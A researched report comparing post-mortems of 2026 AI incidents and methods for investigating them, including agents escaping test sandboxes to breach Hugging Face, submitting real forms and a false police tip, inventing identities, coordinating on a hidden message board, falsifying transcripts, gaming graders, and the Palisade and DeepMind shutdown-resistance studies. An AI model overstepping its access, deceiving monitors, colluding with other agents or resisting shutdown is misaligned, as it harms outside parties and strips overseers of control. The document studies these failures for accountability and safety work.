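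The organisational cause was an omission from Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. The company now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has revised its rating of the risk its models posed that February from very low to low. In April an outside tip led Anthropic to confirm a separate failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labelling firms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also wrote that the discovery of the gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". There is reason to believe this statement because a company gains little by publishing it.

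### Forms sent to real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe the perpetrator. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

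Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A longer list would still have had gaps, because nobody can foresee every kind of page on the web. A technical block on sending data to live sites would have covered the cases that nobody thought of.

In a second case, agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's website after their practice environments failed to load, as Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. The department had processed none of them when they came to light. A safer design would have ended the run when the practice site failed to load. The May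 application was a harmless early warning of the kind near-miss reporting is meant to catch, and if Anthropic had noticed it, the other 19 might not have been sent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers these cases and three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason.

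The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Bot Mutiny reported. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic itself will decide whether the monitoring meets that standard. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI companies.

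### A government tester examines its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that was supposed to break into a simulated network had instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began on 25 July.

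AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Several of the causes AISI lists were its own decisions. To measure the most the models could do, it had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had no monitoring designed to watch a test while it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

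AISI also found that some of the task instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. There is good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. AISI could check this explanation against its own records of runs with the correct instructions. Agents misbehaved in some of those too, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI thinks the rest is partly due to how persistently the agents pursued their goal. It remains unsure when, or whether, they understood that they were acting on the real world.

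Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%. These percentages are not reliable rates of misbehaviour for the two models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. That agent's behaviour may account for several of the nine.

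AISI now plans to require a justification each time a test gets internet access, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour. AISI acknowledges in its report that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. It also describes itself there as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which an outside investigator would have had less reason to include.

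AISI said it would work with METR on an outside review of the incident. On 23 October Anthropic published its own study of the Mythos 5 runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report. AISI designed the test and Anthropic trained the model, so each might emphasise the other's share of the blame. Readers with both organisations' accounts can at least see where they differ.

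### The accounts compared

| Failure | Evidence published | Organisational cause admitted | Check on the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Description of training and release tests, without figures or sample replies | Release went ahead despite testers' doubts, with no sycophancy test | None reported |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | Code, dates and shares of traffic | Too much reliance on noisy tests | New tests that separate working from broken versions |
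| Contractor filter | Number of conversations and result of a later scan | February risk report overlooked the feedback platforms | The scan looked for past harm and did not test the repair |
| Forms on real websites | Short descriptions, organisations unnamed | Instructions did not rule out forms | Internet access off until monitoring proves reliable |
| AISI's cyber test | Counts of runs and actions, with a separate technical report | Outdated judgement about internet access, no live monitoring | Changes planned or under way |

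Companies' accounts give the best evidence when an ordinary software bug caused the failure. Anthropic could publish its faulty code because a few lines revealed little about Claude. To give equally good evidence about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI would have had to publish its reward signals and how it weighted them, which would interest its competitors much more.

The organisations' admissions about themselves are real but fairly shallow. In each account, the organisation identifies a missing test or an outdated assumption, but it rarely discloses who made a decision, what the decision saved or who objected. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash went further and examined Uber's decisions about staffing and supervision. AISI's account comes closest to that depth, because AISI explains why it gave the agents internet access and admits that its reasoning had become outdated.

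In several of the failures, protections that looked separate shared a weakness. A reader who saw only one of these post-mortems could mistake the failure for bad luck. OpenAI's training and its A/B test both rewarded pleasing the user, and one setting turned off both halves of Anthropic's filter. Anthropic found the same problem when it examined another set of incidents, in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

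Companies' accounts are weakest on checking whether the fixes work. The best example of such a check is Anthropic's new tests for infrastructure bugs, because the company could run them on software it knew was broken. OpenAI could have done the same by running its new sycophancy tests on the withdrawn model and publishing the scores. If the tests had failed to flag that model, readers would have known that the repair was inadequate.

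### What companies choose to publish

All these accounts are open to the criticism that the organisation at fault decides what the public learns. It chooses which failures to write about, how severe to call them and when to stop investigating. McGregor's point about liability also applies here.

Companies have less choice about disclosing a failure when outsiders can notice it. Millions of people used the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Claude's users complained for weeks before Anthropic explained the cause, so neither company could have kept quiet for long. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have known that the contractor filter was off, and the company could probably have said nothing. Disclosing the gap counts in Anthropic's favour, but it doesn't show how many similar failures remain unpublished, there or at companies that publish less.

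The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view of the August document in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He considered the report moderately good news, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst.

However, only the companies could have done most of this work. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT had started flattering users, but they could not see the reward signals used to train it. Finding a rare action by an agent can mean searching more records than any company would hand over. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts after the incidents. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts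 to Claude for closer review.

That search followed an earlier one that had missed an incident. In July Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. It wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding it, but readers of a company's published account can't tell an honest omission from a deliberate one.

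The larger search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". This did not rule out milder ones, and the October report on web forms appeared a month later. Anthropic itself decided which cases counted as severe, and it used Claude to screen the records of other Claude models. If the models all fail to recognise the same kinds of misbehaviour, searching more records would not correct that.

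Publishing the underlying records would answer part of the criticism. Anthropic released the full transcript of one of the four incidents so that others could build on its analysis. Its researchers had edited that transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. An outsider can now look for signs the researchers missed or question how they made the edits. But outsiders can't tell from one transcript whether the company picked a representative case.

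Preparing records for outside reviewers can help a company find what it missed. Anthropic discovered the overlooked tests in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. OpenAI also opened its records to outsiders after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in that case readers can compare the company's account with the outsiders' findings.

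## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, investigated three times

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack software. Agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were looking for something that would help them pass the test.

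Hugging Face published the first investigation of the intrusion on 16 July, working from its own logs and without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, based on its infrastructure logs, training records and earlier security alerts. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

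| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Log of about 17,600 actions by the intruder | Infrastructure logs, alerts, test and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine interviews |
| Main reader of the records | An open-weight model from another developer | OpenAI's monitoring models and staff, with outside security advisers | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with spot checks by three researchers |
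| Strongest on | What the intruder did and took | Missed warnings, and what training had rewarded | What the agents wrote about their aims |
| Not covered | Who ran the agents, and why | Who made the decisions behind the missed warnings | Causes in training, safeguards, OpenAI's response |

The three accounts are not independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's longer report, the outside researchers relied on both companies for some technical details of the attack, and OpenAI drew on the researchers' findings. A date that appears in all three accounts may therefore come from a single source.

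### What Hugging Face learned from its logs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when AI software that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff used AI agents to work out the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

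Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Wijk and colleagues encountered the same kind of filter at OpenAI two weeks later, and OpenAI had to switch it off for them. Anyone who expects to investigate AI-driven attacks should probably arrange beforehand to have a model that won't block the work.

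A longer account followed on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran to 23 pages and that OpenAI had contributed to it. A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions on each day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Of the total of about 17,600, 44% took place on 11 July and more than a fifth on 9 July, two days before the break-in, when the agents were leaving the test environment and preparing. The counts don't measure damage, since one action can copy a whole repository and a thousand can fail.

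The log was good evidence of what the intruder did but didn't help identify it, since an agent trying to pass a test can leave much the same trail as a criminal's agent. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model had powered the agents, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an unrestricted open model possible. It described an attacker "bound by no usage policy" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

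The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The match was strong because each company had collected its evidence separately, as with the Uber and Volvo data that the NTSB compared after the Tempe crash.

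### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's most valuable contribution is a list of occasions when it could have acted sooner.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
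| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weakness |
| 7 July | – | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The first sighting in May came eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in.

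The restart looks especially bad in hindsight. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the open internet at 00:06 on 8 July. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received begin at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the repair may have held for only three hours of testing. Responders had treated the July outage as a security flaw in one service, and they fixed that flaw without addressing the agents' habit of looking for such flaws. In CAST's terms, they repaired one control without considering the behavior of the agents it had to contain.

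Information also failed to spread within the company. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say why, who decided to let the June test continue, or what that person knew about the sighting in May. An NTSB investigator would have asked the staff involved those questions and published the answers.

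OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for a wider audience, than in its technical report. The summary admits a mistake by saying that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to such signals. AI monitors now read the chain of thought of agents in training and testing, and alert staff at any hour if something looks severe. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart.

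The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when the staff on duty let the test continue despite a genuine alert. But for now the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have counted as one.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Those monitors existed in some form before July, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors it used in its review with hindsight from this incident, and a known case is much easier to catch than a new one.

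### What training had rewarded

Only OpenAI could look for causes in training. It had AI monitors reread reasoning, actions and results from millions of past runs. Cheating and attempts to probe the surroundings for weaknesses had both become more common over the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another task required a social media post to carry a particular time, but the agent's tools could not set one. The agent gave itself powers it was not supposed to have, changed the time and was rewarded. Nobody at OpenAI had meant to teach either behaviour. The second task was probably broken, and training on a very large scale makes it hard to find every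 broken task.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat over one training run, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together using a tool provided for that purpose.

These trends are good evidence that training had opportunities to teach the behaviour, but they don't prove that it did. OpenAI reports no ablation that removed the bad tasks to test this. In its summary, OpenAI is suitably cautious, writing that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

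The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. ExploitGym, the hacking test, has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks appeared there more than 40 times as often as the rest ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) is about 47).

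The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 22%. If the estimate is right, models must have found correct answers to some of these tasks in other ways. That could easily have happened, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, not how the agent got it.

OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. Part of the reason is that an agent that runs for days has longer to come across it. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally run under. It reported that, in preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise outside systems "can drop" more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal, although "can drop" describes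 a favourable result and OpenAI gives no range.

### Three researchers, six days

OpenAI agreed to the outside inquiry on 29 July, eight days after it had disclosed its part in the intrusion. The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in wider use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
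5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's own framework. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whose answer is the most likely to shift attention from the model to the test. It was still a fair question, given the figures on impossible tasks.

The original plan allowed two days. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received about 200. They did not get a complete copy of the message board until late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not reach confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August.

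On that second visit, the researchers tested how complete their evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the test with a bigger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much larger set of transcripts, using a simple search for every agent that had used the board, and the researchers returned on 15 and 16 August to read it.

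This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. If the set had been missing the agents that wrote 5% of all messages, there would have been a less than 4% chance of tracing at least 99. Because some transcripts had gaps, the researchers estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

The extra visits changed the findings. After the first two, the researchers still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. On the third, they discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which an earlier search had missed. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the researchers would have acknowledged the gaps in their report, but its answer to one of its seven questions would still have been wrong by omission.

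The team worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free computing credits. The team used roughly $400,000 worth of these to have AI models read the records.

### What the researchers found

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but without its usual filters against hacking. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

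The agents generally knew that hacking Hugging Face was not allowed. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the hacking was an intended part of the test. A search of every transcript found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

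Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied, even though it had found the email account on a system that agents had already hacked. A few agents refused to join the attack at all.

Many agents also worked for the group to their own disadvantage. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, so that other agents could learn from the results. Agents with little time left came under pressure to volunteer. The researchers concluded that the agents together achieved several things that no single agent of similar ability was likely to have managed, and some of the experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone. Studying one transcript, however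 carefully, would not have revealed this.

Agents put a lot of effort into deceiving the program they thought would grade them and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were at Hugging Face, where agents attached bland, false descriptions to malicious material.

Almost all of this effort was unnecessary. Early on, many agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the grader would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent that submitted its cheated answer would have passed and would have had no reason to target Hugging Face.

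### Two accounts of motive

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were looking mainly for information about the grader.

Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model read the transcripts and labelled every motive the agents had expressed. It labelled 97 agents as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

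The split between the two motives is uncertain. Nearly every agent expressed both, and an agent hunting for records of earlier attempts might have wanted either the answers or clues about how OpenAI had graded those attempts. The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely. Agents that joined at the peak may also have had different reasons from the few that had started the attack hours before.

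OpenAI's summary post is closer to the outside researchers' view. In it, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a main cause, but adds that worries about the grader kept many agents working on Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer. The outside researchers' account is probably better because it explains why agents that already had an answer kept going.

How to prevent another intrusion depends on what the agents were looking for. If they were looking for solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would have removed the motive. If they were looking for information about the grader, that would have done little. Telling them how the grader worked would have ended the search, but it would also have told them that cheating would be rewarded. In either case, it would help to remove impossible tasks, or to reward agents for reporting them and stopping. OpenAI plans to do the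 second.

The two reports also conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The outside researchers found clear falsification in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. The outside researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they had no chance to raise the discrepancy beforehand.

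### The limits of the outside inquiry

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. Nor did it cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR regards as half of a full investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the missed warnings.

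The researchers could not query the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI reported that its own staff couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the researchers from rerunning the model in varied situations, as METR's framework recommends. They could describe what the agents did in July but couldn't find out what else the agents would have done in other situations.

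Investigators, such as those who study plane crashes, don't usually expect the system under investigation to have falsified its own records. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests. The team argues that if agents had managed a falsification large enough to escape notice, there should also have been signs of intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The automated search missed at least one falsification the team already knew about, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

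Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one full-time reader about 65 years. The team had six days, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading.

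GPT-5.6 Sol was not a good investigator. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered. One of its agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

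Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model in any outright lies, but they doubt that they would have noticed one. They worry that reading about agents helping each other might have encouraged the model to protect those agents. They also worry that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The findings about cooperation therefore need some caution, though the counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the anecdotes.

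Having another developer's model analyze a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check. Hugging Face had used another developer's model for its own analysis, but only by accident, because it chose GLM-5.2 before it knew which models were responsible. OpenAI might well have objected to sending its most sensitive records to a competitor's model, but running an open-weight model on its own premises would have avoided most of that problem.

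### Was it independent?

Critics deny that this was an independent investigation, and they have a case. OpenAI chose the period and supplied all the data, and the researchers needed its agreement on the questions. It could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the arrangement. The researchers had gathered more than 100 passages of raw reasoning for their private report, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of them verbatim. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts, and readers can't tell what the emphasis would otherwise have been.

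The researchers still kept control of their conclusions and could tell readers if the redactions mattered. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions. OpenAI also let them return twice after they showed that its first selections of data were inadequate, and the fuller data led to findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome.

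METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from giving outsiders access after the next serious incident. The researchers acknowledge that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent.

The investigators did not work for OpenAI or take its money, so they were more independent than the law firm that Cruise paid to investigate its dealings with regulators. But OpenAI had invited them, so they were less independent than the NTSB, which can issue a subpoena and doesn't need Uber or Tesla to invite it back. METR does need to be invited back, and it remains under that pressure even though it has acknowledged it.

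The choice of questions probably affected the public record more than the redactions did. Nobody from outside OpenAI examined why the tests continued after 27 June or resumed on 7 July. OpenAI made those decisions, not its agents, and an accident board would have spent much of its time on them. OpenAI let researchers in voluntarily, and whether any law required it to report the incident is a separate question.

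### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's inquiry at Anthropic became public in September 2026, while it was still under way. It follows the four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's four cases should be easier to investigate than OpenAI's. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, each involved a single agent running for between 10 and 34 hours. A small team could read all four transcripts instead of relying on an AI model's summary. The test instructions are also simple enough to compare. In all four cases, Claude was told that it had no internet access, which was false, and the instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

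The remaining question is narrower than the one at OpenAI, where agents plainly knew they were out of bounds. At Anthropic, investigators have to establish when, if ever, each agent realised that its target was real, and what it did next. Reading the transcripts will only partly answer this. Anthropic has already replayed an edited version of one transcript with Claude Mythos 5, so METR could ask to run its own variations. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's model because it was locked away.

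## Experiments that test an explanation of a failure

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about whether the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get test answers or to learn about the grader, and without an experiment both sides can only interpret what the agents wrote. If OpenAI's model were still available, investigators could restore agents to the moment before they joined the attack, tell half of them that the grader checked only the final answer, and count how many in each half still attacked. If far fewer of the informed agents did so, uncertainty about the grader was a cause.

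### Why a transcript is not enough

An event that comes before a failure in a transcript may or may not have caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run isn't enough to tell which. They point to MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. One group of these failures involves agents that don't check their work properly, but MAST's developers found that these "appear frequently even in successful runs". An analyst who read only failed runs would often see poor checking and might blame it for failures it didn't cause.

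Counting labels across many transcripts doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through a reply from an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design and doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous.

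### Rerunning the agent with one change

Suppose an agent tidying a company's files deletes a folder that it should have archived. The investigator suspects that the instruction to "clear out old projects" caused the deletion. She restores the files and the conversation to the point just before the deletion, lets the agent continue, and repeats this for 200 runs. The agent deletes the folder in 60 of them. She then changes the instruction to say that old projects belong in the archive and does another 200 runs from the same point. The agent deletes the folder in 16 of these.

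The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the usual one for comparing two rates:

difference = 60/200 − 16/200 = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.038

95% interval = 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.038, or about 0.15 to 0.29

The new instruction cuts the deletion rate by 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of 15 to 29. If the runs are independent, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

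The result also gives a lower bound on the chance that the new instruction would have prevented the original deletion. Out of every 100 runs, about 30 fail under the old instruction and 8 under the new one. Even if all 8 would have failed under either instruction, the new one would have prevented 22 of the 30 failures, so the chance is at least 73%, before allowing for sampling error.

The experiment doesn't prove that ambiguity was the problem. The new instruction is also longer, and it mentions the archive, which may have reminded the agent that one existed. A third set of runs, with an instruction that is just as long but still vague, would help separate these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show why this model tends to delete things when an instruction is unclear, or how often it would do so in another company's files. The remaining 8% must have some other cause.

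Investigators can change the agent's history as well as its instructions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by other researchers that kept the wording of a wrong claim but changed its apparent source. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when it seemed to come from their own earlier reasoning. Someone reading a transcript could see that an agent had failed to correct itself, but would be unlikely to guess that the claim's apparent source mattered so much.

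A change to the history can also create a situation that could never have happened. If an agent deletes a file at step 40 and the investigator removes that step from its record, the file is still missing, but the agent's record implies that it exists. This experiment tests the effect of what the agent reads. To test the effect of the deletion itself, the investigator has to go back to step 39 or restore the file too.

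### Restoring the original conditions

To rerun a failure, an investigator needs the exact model, its settings and tools, and a copy of whatever it was working on. The longest run in METR's inquiry at Anthropic lasted 34 hours. Repeating it 400 times would take 13,600 agent-hours, while repeating only its last half hour 400 times would take 200. Whether the experiment is practical therefore depends on having good snapshots to restart from.

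But copies restored from the same snapshot can match each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies of the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

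The final result was the same in every condition, so anyone who checked only the outcome would have missed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how well a restored run matches the original before they draw conclusions from it. They found no earlier study that reported this measurement.

A comparison of failure rates, like the one with the deleted folder, doesn't require exact replay. The restored runs only need to fail about as often as uninterrupted ones would. This matters because customers who use a model over the internet often can't reproduce a run exactly.

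Some incidents are too dangerous to repeat in the original setting. Rerunning the agent that sent the Philadelphia police 200 false tips could send them more, so the investigator has to build a copy of the website. The agent may notice that the copy is fake and behave differently.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs, according to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). The result attracted attention because people have worried for decades that capable machines would resist being turned off.

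Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, because a model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade then tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when Palisade told it to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test for the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each version 1,000 times. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

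| What the team told Gemini | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; a shutdown notice arrives partway through | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
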